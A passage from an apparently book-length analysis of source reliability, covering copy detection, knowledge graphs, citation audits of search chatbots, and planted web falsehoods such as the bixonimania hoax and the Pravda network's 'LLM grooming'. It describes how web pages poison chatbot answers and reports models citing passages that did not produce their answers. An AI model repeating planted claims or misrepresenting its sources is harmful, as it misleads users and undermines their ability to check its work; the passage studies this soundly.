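The model assumes that sources are independent. If three more pages copied Kenya from one of the two that already had it, Kenya's weight would rise from 15² to 15⁵, or 759,375, and its probability from 0.004 to 0.94. The next round would lower the estimated accuracy of the four correct pages and raise that of the copiers, making the mistake harder to undo. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions real falsehoods that spread across sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

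Copying is seldom acknowledged, so Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), infer it from the mistakes that sources share. Two good encyclopedias will agree on most facts because both are right, but two independent sources will rarely make the same mistake because there are many ways to be wrong.

Let e be the probability that a source gets a fact wrong on its own, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the share of its values that a copier copies. The probabilities that two sources agree on one fact are then:

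| | If independent | If one copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the true value | (1 − e)² | c(1 − e) + (1 − c)(1 − e)² |
| Both give the same false value | e²/n | ce + (1 − c)e²/n |

With the parameters the researchers used for a set of online bookstores (e = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8), agreeing on a true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, while agreeing on a false one multiplies them by about 400. If the initial probability of copying is 0.2, ten shared true values raise it to 0.61, but one shared false value raises it to 0.99. This assumes that all wrong values are equally likely. Many sources could independently list the same out-of-date address, so sharing one is much weaker evidence of copying. The paper includes an extension for such cases.

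The researchers illustrate the method with the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is entirely correct, and sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3 with a few changes.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
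| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong employers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Weighting votes by each source's accuracy makes this worse, because sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority most often and so look the most accurate. The copy-detection method counts a probable copy as a fraction of a vote. For Halevy, this reduces Washington's three votes to 1.25 and Google's two to 1.85, so the method correctly picks Google. Carey's employer is still wrong, because BEA has 1.25 votes while UC Irvine and AT&T have one each. When the method also estimates accuracy, source 1 gains weight and all five answers are correct by the fourth round.

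The researchers also used listings from 877 online bookstores to work out who wrote various books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of them. A plain vote among the stores was right for 71 percent of those books. Weighting votes by each store's accuracy raised this to 79 percent, allowing for copying between stores raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without detecting copying did worse than a plain vote.

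The method is partly circular, because detecting copying depends on identifying false values, which in turn depends on detecting copying. If it began with a simple vote, a mistake that most sources had copied would look like the truth, and the copiers would appear to share only correct values. The first round therefore allows for both possibilities. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) studies AI agents built on the same underlying model, which tend to make the same mistakes, and finds that shared errors nevertheless become a worse signal when the dependent group is the majority. It identifies such groups from provenance, or from how often their answers coincide, without first deciding which answers are true, and then counts each group as roughly one vote.

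Dong and her colleagues also simulated attacks on a collection of 25 sources. Even 1,000 false sources couldn't change the accepted value of one fact if they copied everything from each other. Four could if their leader was right about everything else and the others copied only 80 percent of its values and filled in the rest at random. Their accuracy on other facts made the false value credible. Changing five facts this way took more than 700 sources.

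Neither Google project detected copying in this way. Knowledge Vault counted each web domain once per triple, so repetition within one site did not raise the count, but a claim that five sites copied from the same newsletter still counted five times. Li, Dong and colleagues note in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that detecting copies could make truth discovery 10 to 100 times slower.

The wording of news articles is another clue to copying, but a limited one. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measures copying in 200,000 news articles and tests whether a report mentions people, places or other entities that earlier reports of the event don't. The test recognised most copies that language models had reworded, but few of the ordinary news reports that derived from the same source. If a reporter rewrites a press release and adds some background, a direct record of the story's source would be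 more useful than any of these methods.

### Wikidata: references without probabilities

Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that volunteers have edited since 2012, is a knowledge graph that keeps such a record for many of its facts but doesn't estimate how likely they are to be true. Each statement gives a value for a property of an item. Editors can add qualifiers, such as the date of a population figure, and references to the value's sources. They also rank each statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. An item can have conflicting statements. A simple query returns the preferred values, or the normal ones if none are preferred, and leaves out deprecated ones.

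If Wikidata had an entry for Northfield Paper, an editor could record Calder as its owner and cite the newsletter. After the retraction, the editor could deprecate the statement and give a reason, which would keep the claim on record and discourage others from adding it again. A user could search for every other statement that cites the newsletter. Users with different opinions of the newsletter could apply different rules to the same data, as Green and colleagues wanted for shared databases.

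But the print shop's assistant couldn't use a rank to decide whether to pay Calder's invoice, because a rank doesn't indicate, even roughly, how likely a claim is to be true. Editors often mark the latest population figure as preferred and leave older ones at normal rank, although the older figures may be just as certain for their own dates. A qualifier can mark a claim as alleged or hypothetical, but that is as vague as the Admiralty Code's labels. The assistant would have to work out its own credence from the references, which don't include the sources' track records or show which sources copied from one another. Many statements have no reference, or cite only the Wikipedia edition from which somebody imported the value.

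### Knowledge graphs built by language models

Language models have made extraction much more reliable. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 triples that a language model had extracted for research questions and found problems with 2.4 percent. About 0.65 percent of all the triples had no basis in the evidence, 0.27 percent distorted it, and the remaining problem triples were only loosely related to it. In Google's 2014 collection, roughly 70 percent of the triples were false. If one in 25 of those errors came from the page itself, as in the sample, source errors affected about 3 percent of all triples. This estimate is very rough, but if web pages are still wrong about that often, their errors may now be as common as the extractor's.

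Even so, some recent systems evaluate triples without evaluating their sources. *Less is More* (2025) has a language model score the reliability of each triple and removes those with low scores. The model receives only the subject, predicate and object, so it could easily reject a true but surprising claim about a company sale and accept a false one that sounds plausible.

*From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) uses more evidence but combines it into one number. It multiplies a base confidence by two factors, one for how directly the text supports the triple and one for how strongly. An optional step then compares the triple with up to 30 earlier ones and adds 0.15 if they support it or subtracts 0.3 if they contradict it. If an article explicitly reports Calder's purchase, with a base confidence of 0.9 and a strength of 0.8, the triple gets 0.72. If the system then processes a copy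 of the article, the new triple can get 0.87 because the earlier one supports it. The formula doesn't account for the source's reliability or whether both triples came from the same article.

Language models can also make provenance more precise. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that a model can return the exact passage behind each triple, so a person or program can check the triple against it. This check can catch extraction errors, but the system still needs other evidence about the claim or the site to catch errors in the source itself.

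A graph can also come from a language model's own knowledge. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes one with 38 million triples. A person checked a sample against the web and found that 94.5 percent were true and 2 percent false. This is far more accurate than Google's raw extractions, so a user could reasonably start with a high credence in any one triple. But if a triple is false, nobody can look up which text the model learned it from, or find the other triples that depend on the same text.

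## Retrieval-augmented generation: what citations and source labels do to an answer

A retrieval-augmented system can cite the passages it fetches for an answer. Each citation records the source of one sentence, but readers may also take it as a sign that the sentence is true.

Suppose the print shop's owner asks who owns Northfield Paper, and the assistant replies "Calder Group owns Northfield Paper" with a link to a business website. The owner can't tell from the link alone whether the page supports the answer, whether the assistant got the answer from that page, whether the website is usually right about company sales, or how sure the assistant is. The page might say only that the companies were in talks. If it does report the sale, the assistant might already have known about it and picked the page afterwards. The website might have copied the story from an unreliable newsletter. And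 the assistant could write the same sentence with a credence of 0.6 or 0.99.

AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, have gone wrong in more than one of these ways. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (Miami Herald, 2026; first published in the New York Times) describes a summary that gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. One of the three linked pages had no opening date, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. Another summary misreported a good source. It linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own list of inductees, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

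### Measuring whether a page supports a sentence

Most research on citations has measured whether the cited sources support the answer. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed a test that people can apply by hand, in which a sentence is attributable to a source if a reader would agree with it after adding "according to this source". Gao and colleagues automated a similar test in ALCE, a benchmark published in 2023. One model cites passages for each sentence it writes, and a second model checks whether those passages imply the sentence.

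ALCE reports citation recall, the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute to that support. Suppose the assistant writes two sentences about Calder. The first cites a page that supports it and a page about something else, and the second has no citation. Recall is 1/2 because one of the two sentences is supported, and precision is 1/2 because one of the two citations supports its sentence.

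Such scores can reward unnecessary citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat the question, and none to "three months".

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also measures what an answer fails to cite, by checking every statement against every listed source. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. There are ten pairs in which a listed source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10.

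When sources copy one another, rewarding thoroughness can make one report look like several. If five websites carry the newsletter's story about Calder, the assistant gets full marks for thoroughness by citing all five. DeepTRACE also measures source necessity, which would count only one of the five as needed. But it would do the same for five independent reports, because the measure depends only on which statements each page supports.

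### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools in August 2025. In GPT-5's deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, 79 percent of citations were accurate, and the listed sources did not support 12.5 percent of relevant statements. In GPT-5's ordinary web search, 31 percent of citations were accurate, and the listed sources did not support 59 percent of relevant statements. A language model made these judgements, which correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

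Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited research reports written by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cases in which the page supported the claim ranged from only 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who glances at the linked page will therefore usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't support the claim.

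The paper's "Fact Check" score measures whether the cited page supports a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. The paper's software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was not meant to cover.

Two models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to search more. When GPT-5.4 could call its tools only twice, the pages it cited supported 79 percent of its claims, but with 150 calls they supported 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic, so both models apparently found suitable pages but mixed up what each one contained. When a system lists sources so that its claims can be traced, a longer list can therefore be a less accurate record.

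Other audits report quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another, DRACO, which uses tasks from the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The benchmarks differ in their questions, judges and rules for what counts as a claim, so these percentages are more useful for comparing systems within one audit than for estimating how often citations fail in general.

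Accuracy and support can also move in opposite directions. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with short factual questions in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent, according to the Miami Herald. But Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that only 39 percent of the later answers were both correct and fully supported by the linked passages.

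Press coverage emphasised a rise in correct but incompletely supported answers, from 37 to 56 percent. Webb's account shows that this comparison covers 158 questions and that the percentages are shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42 and 60 percent. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, but the sample includes only questions for which Oumi's software could find the exact passage that Google linked to. An answer also counted as incompletely supported if any side remark lacked support. Google objected that the question set contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Oumi sells the kind of technology it used to check the answers.

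Journalists have found similar problems without using a model as judge. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union, they evaluated more than 3,000 answers that four assistants gave about the news. DW, one of the 22 broadcasters that took part, reports that 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major factual errors.

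### Citations chosen after the answer

A page can support a sentence that it did not help produce. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, it may have used the page, or it may have written "Berlin" from memory and then attached a passage containing that word. Wallat and colleagues call the citation correct in both cases, but faithful only if the page helped cause the answer. They call the second case post-rationalisation.

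Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. After the model answered a question, they copied a few words from its answer onto the end of a different passage and asked again. The words were usually a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", that adds no information by itself. The model cited the altered passage for the same statement 57 percent of the time when the passage was on topic but previously uncited, and 12 percent of the time when it was a random one.

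In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

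This happened with 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and with 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57 percent, because the model, citation format and scoring differed.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model would have cited the same passage without the added words. In the main version of the test it never did, because they chose passages that the model hadn't cited for that sentence. In another version, they altered a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The original answers therefore cited it 100 percent of the time, and the new answers cited it somewhere 79 to 90 percent of the time, so the high rate is not strong evidence of post-rationalisation.

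The study also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages although they had learned in training to run their own searches. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the training reward didn't depend on which passage an agent cited.

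It is less certain that these models wrote their answers first. Qwen might have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage does contain part of the claim, so a model that cites it could be following its instructions. Either way, the experiments show that a few copied words can redirect a citation, so citations are a poor record of where an answer came from.

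The surrounding software can log which passages were in the model's input, but not which of them affected the answer. A developer could remove the cited page and ask again, as Wallat and colleagues' definition suggests, but this fails when sources repeat each other. If five pages carry the Calder story, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model used none of them. The developer would have to remove all five at once, which requires knowing that they are copies.

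Unfaithful citations also interfere with retractions. When the newsletter withdraws its story, the assistant can search for earlier answers that cite it. The assistant will miss an answer that came from the newsletter but cites another page, and it may withdraw one that cites the newsletter but didn't depend on it.

### When labelled sources disagree

Systems often show the model where each passage came from, in the hope that it will give more weight to better sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether it does in *Whose Facts Win?*. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, buildings, products and other entities by changing one detail, such as a birth date or a budget. Because the entities were invented, no model could know the right answer.

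They showed each pair to 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and asked a question with two possible answers. They first measured the probability a model gave to each answer without labels, then attributed one description to, say, a government registry and the other to a social media user, and measured again. The preference for a source is the change in probability:

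preference = P(answer A, with labels) − P(answer A, without labels)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without labels and 0.62 when A is labelled as coming from the government and B from a social media user, its preference for the government is 12 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair in both orders because many models favour an answer based on whether it comes first or second.

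All 13 models gave more weight to a description with a named source than to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above individual people and social media users. Eleven of them ranked both governments and newspapers above both individual people and social media users. The models also tended to give more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

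This ranking compares types of source, and none of the invented sources had a record of being right or wrong, so it is closer to a first impression than to an estimate of reliability. When the researchers asked a model directly which of two sources was more credible, its answer significantly contradicted its behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

The labels seldom led models to choose "Can't be answered" when it was offered as a third option. Most models still gave nearly all the probability to the two conflicting answers. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness across 541 cases where an agent's memory contains a conflict that the evidence can't resolve. Five models detected the conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their advice or requested the missing information.

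### Repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then set a claim from one government source, the highest-ranked type, against a claim from social media, the lowest-ranked type, and varied how often the social media claim appeared.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| Two copies, each from a different user | 33.9 |
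| One copy, with two users named above it | 6.2 |

The models preferred the government's claim to a user's, but showing the same user's claim twice reversed this preference in every model, although the second copy added no evidence. Two copies from different users had only a slightly larger effect. When a single copy appeared under both users' names, the models still preferred the government's claim, even though this is the same evidence as a separate copy from each user. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text.

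An assistant that retrieves five copies of the newsletter's story is exposed to this effect even if it labels every page correctly. The developer could merge the copies and list their sources above a single version, which is easy when the text is identical but harder when websites have reworded it. Merging may also give independent reports too little weight. Two independent witnesses should count for considerably more than one, and a shift of 6.2 points may be too small. The software can avoid relying on the layout by working out which reports are independent and calculating a credence before the model writes its answer.

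The researchers also told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This moved the models back towards the original ranking, but in most cases did not fully restore it.

Fine-tuning (further training) worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, to give the same answer with repetition as the original model gave without it. The training minimised

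0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' probabilities match. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary inputs, and the second makes it disregard repetition. They trained it on newspapers and named people, and tested it on governments and social media users.

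With an added instruction to consider credibility, the fine-tuned model was less affected by repetition of an unsourced claim. When the claim was set against a government source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points (a 79.2 percent reduction), and the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. Against social media, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The original model's preference for the government over social media was only 3.4 points, so almost any amount of repetition would have outweighed the source label in that model.

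These experiments used short tables, equally plausible claims and a forced choice with no reasoning beforehand. A larger model that reasons before answering might notice that two tables are identical. Schuster and colleagues tested the fine-tuning on only one model and don't know whether it would work in a realistic retrieval system. Even a model that ignores repetition still relies on the labels, which may be wrong. If a website falsely presents itself as a government registry and the software copies that description into the label, the model may give a false claim the weight of an official record.

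### RA-RAG: one answer per source

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, by Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), takes the weighing of sources away from the model. Their system, RA-RAG, divides the collection of documents by source and has the model answer the question separately from each source's documents. A source with nothing relevant gets "I don't know". The system then groups answers that mean the same thing and holds a weighted vote:

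chosen answer = the answer u with the largest sum of vᵢ over all sources i that gave u

Here vᵢ is the weight of source i. Repetition within one website has no effect because each source gets one vote, however many pages it publishes.

The system finds the weights with a simple form of truth discovery, the approach behind Google's Knowledge-Based Trust. It starts with equal weights, asks all the sources a set of test questions, and takes the winning answer to each question as correct. A source's estimated reliability w is the share of its answers, ignoring "I don't know", that agree with the winners. The system then sets the source's weight to v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the process with the new weights. A source that guesses at random among N possible answers is right 1/N of the time, so it gets a weight of 0.

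In one of the paper's examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 give November 2018, one with 0.89 gives November 2017, and three others give no answer. A simple majority vote gives 2018. RA-RAG weights the votes by estimated reliability. With six sources, the weights for 2018 are 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, and the weight for 2017 is 4.34, so RA-RAG correctly selects 2017.

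Hwang and colleagues built collections of true and false documents from sources of varying reliability and tested RA-RAG on them. It was more accurate than ordinary retrieval and simple majority voting. It also stayed accurate when most of nine sources were usually false, while simple majority voting did much worse. Querying every source can require a lot of processing, so the system normally goes through them from most to least reliable and stops after four provide relevant answers. With 1,000 sources, this cut the amount of text processed by 99.1 percent and lowered accuracy only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

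The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, close to the 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from fact-checks. Some of the news articles may have reported the fact-checkers' verdicts, which would make the task easier. The researchers expect the method to work less well on specialised topics, where there are fewer sources to compare.

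The formula has no term for copying between sources, so copied errors can outvote accurate reports. Suppose a system has seven sources, four of which copy everything from a newsletter that is right 60 percent of the time, while the other three are independent and always right. Whenever the newsletter is wrong, the four copies outvote the other three. The system therefore estimates the copies' reliability at 1.0 and the accurate sources' at 0.6. The new weights are 6 for each copy and 3.2 for each accurate source, so the next false story wins by 24 to 9.6, and further rounds change nothing.

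If the system had information about the copying and counted the four sites as one vote, the accurate sources would win 3 to 1 in the first round and the estimates would be correct. The copy detection method that Dong and colleagues developed for online bookstores could provide this information.

RA-RAG stores source reliability separately but doesn't produce a credence. Its output would have been identical if no source had disagreed with the 2017 date. A system could report the margin of the vote, but it would first have to compare its results with known answers to measure how often answers that win by a given margin are correct.

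### What citations do to readers

Readers may not correct for some of these problems, because a citation they don't check can raise their confidence in an answer without adding any evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People reported more trust in answers that had citations, even when these were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

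More encouragingly, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it provided sources. The 308 participants in the experiment used the model to answer factual questions. They had to give their own answers, so they may have had more reason to check the model's than people who were only rating their trust. Explanations without sources made participants rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong.

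The wording of an answer does little to help readers judge how sure to be. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that Perplexity's search tool wrote in a very confident tone in more than 90 percent of its answers to debate questions, and gave only one side in over 83 percent.

Checking a link can also wrongly reassure a reader. Someone who opened the altered page about the Batman cartoon would find the words "Heath Ledger plays the" and might conclude that the answer came from there. If the print shop's owner opens all five links about Calder, he or she will find the sale reported on each page and may become far more confident than a single newsletter report justifies.

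## False claims planted on the web and repeated by chatbots

A false claim on a web page can reach a chatbot's answer through live search or through training. In live search, a form of retrieval-augmented generation, the software has the page's address and could show it. In training, developers use the page, along with a vast number of other documents, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights contain no record of which document contributed what, so the operator can't look up the source of a falsehood that comes from them.

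Timing often shows whether a chatbot got a claim from its training data or from a web search. Training and releasing a model takes months, so an answer that repeats a web page published yesterday almost certainly came from a search.

### A reporter's page about himself

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini copied his text almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim.

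Anyone who looked at the page could see that it was on Germain's little-known personal site and that he had ranked himself first. The chatbots' answers presented the page's contents as fact, sometimes with a link. Readers could have learned most of what they needed to know from the words "according to Germain's own website". They get the same information from a link only if they follow it, and Germain says that few people do.

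Companies exploit the same weakness. Germain mentions a study in which about 44 percent of ChatGPT's answers to "what is the best" questions cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first.

After Germain's story appeared, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself the champion, but the chatbot still named Germain. He suspects that one reason was his own BBC article, which repeated the hot dog claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, a label giving only the source would have made matters worse, because it would have attached the BBC's name to a claim the BBC had denied. The record also has to include whether the source asserts or rejects the claim.

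Both companies' answers soon changed. Gizmodo found that Google's summary no longer named any hot dog champion and, when pressed, mentioned a "misinformation case" without linking to Germain's page or to the BBC. When asked for real information, ChatGPT traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to it. Both answers now gave the claim the right credence, but only ChatGPT's included the source readers needed to check the reason.

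### Bixonimania, from blog post to medical journal

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to show her students how language models pick up information. In March 2024 she posted two blog entries about it, followed by two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on 26 April and 6 May.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), carries a notice that nobody has peer-reviewed it. Its methods section describes "fifty made-up individuals", and its funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* translates the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "lying loser". A reader could also spot errors in the content without knowing anything about the authors. The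 "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green to red, and the patients have skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the made-up disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. Some of the questions had named the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

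She had designed the experiment around training data, and press accounts mostly describe it that way. But the April answers appeared within weeks of the blog posts and before the second preprint existed, which suggests they came from live search. Later answers could have come from either training data or live search, and the published accounts don't distinguish between the two.

Live search may also explain why the jokes did so little to stop chatbots from repeating the claims. The abstract reads much like that of an ordinary clinical trial, and the plainest admissions are in the methods and funding sections. A system that splits documents into passages could retrieve the abstract without those sections. If the software had attached "preprint, not peer-reviewed" to every passage, it would have retrieved that warning along with the abstract. But the label would not have included the admission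 that the participants were made up unless someone or something had read the whole paper before writing it.

In November 2024 the claim appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence of its discussion calls bixonimania an emerging form of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and gives a numbered reference, without indicating that the reference is a preprint.

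A simple source label can't prevent this kind of laundering. A chatbot that attributed the claim to a peer-reviewed dermatology paper would have correctly named its immediate source. However, the 250 patients provided no evidence about bixonimania, and the journal's sentence had no better support than the preprint it cited. To detect this, a system would have to follow the reference and record where the claim started. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the models treat the disease as more real, although she describes no before-and-after measurement.

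*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* had contacted the journal, according to the article *Bixonimania* in the newsletter AI Central. The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' paper on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it. A search system can find both notices, but a model trained before they appeared may still contain the claim, with nothing to connect it to either paper.

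### The Pravda network: a third of answers or a twentieth?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites look independent of one another, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* notes, but much of their content is copied. Few people seem to read them; The Decoder reports that one site has fewer than 1,000 daily visitors.

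In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued that the real audience of a Moscow-based "news" network was AI systems. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. They put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. Publishing in bulk to influence language models has become known as LLM grooming.

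A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test and reached a very different figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they found that only 5 percent of answers supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Claims | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 5 prompts adapted from NewsGuard, 5 matching obscure Pravda stories, 3 on widely debunked claims |
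| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Debunked it | 48.22% | not counted separately |
| Gave no answer | 18.22% | not counted separately |

NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. Gizmodo's account of the audit gives a separate figure for debunking, so any such confusion must have happened when NewsGuard sorted the answers.

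The choice of claims probably can't explain the whole gap. Alyukov and colleagues collected 160 answers to the five prompts they adapted from NewsGuard. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood had been among those 160, the rate would have been only 13 percent. NewsGuard also tested six other chatbots, and a third of its prompts came from the imagined propagandist. Neither sample is representative of how often ordinary users meet these claims, since both started from falsehoods that the network had published.

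Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of what they saw to data voids, topics on which reliable pages are scarce. Of their 34 answers with links to Pravda sites, 20 came from the five obscure prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's five, and none from the three about widely debunked claims, which fits this explanation well. If the network's volume had been decisive, the links should have appeared in answers about widely debunked claims too.

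The two explanations can overlap, because a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. The researchers doubt that Pravda does this, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But Germain filled a void with one page, so most of the 3.6 million articles may have been unnecessary for a sufficiently obscure question.

Four of the answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation campaigns, while a third presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Labelling all 150 Pravda sites as a single source that "republishes Russian state media" would have corrected the impression that two comparable sources disagreed.

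Keeping a claim's source apart from its strength would have done little for most of the false answers, because 17 of the 21 didn't rely on a link to the Pravda network. Gemini produced 14 of the 21, whereas nearly all the Pravda links were in Copilot's answers. Gemini may have taken the claims from other pages or from its training, or made them up. The researchers think invention is unlikely, because several chatbots supported the same falsehoods.

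The study was small, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Its results also depended partly on chance. When the researchers gave the same prompt to separate instances of Gemini, the verdict on the false claim differed 17 percent of the time on average, so a single answer from a chatbot is weak evidence either way.

### Source labels in training

Developers can leave documents from sources they distrust out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers blocked web domains linked to propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers sorted that text into 200 topics and removed those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

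Blocking domains misses propaganda that other sites have copied, and blocking topics also removes accurate reports about the war. The developers also deleted repeated text, but mostly within one language at a time, so this wouldn't catch a story that the Pravda network had translated into twenty languages.

The community a model was built for is also not a good guide to what it will repeat. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open-weight models on Russian disinformation and found that the make-up and languages of the training text and the format of the prompt mattered more.

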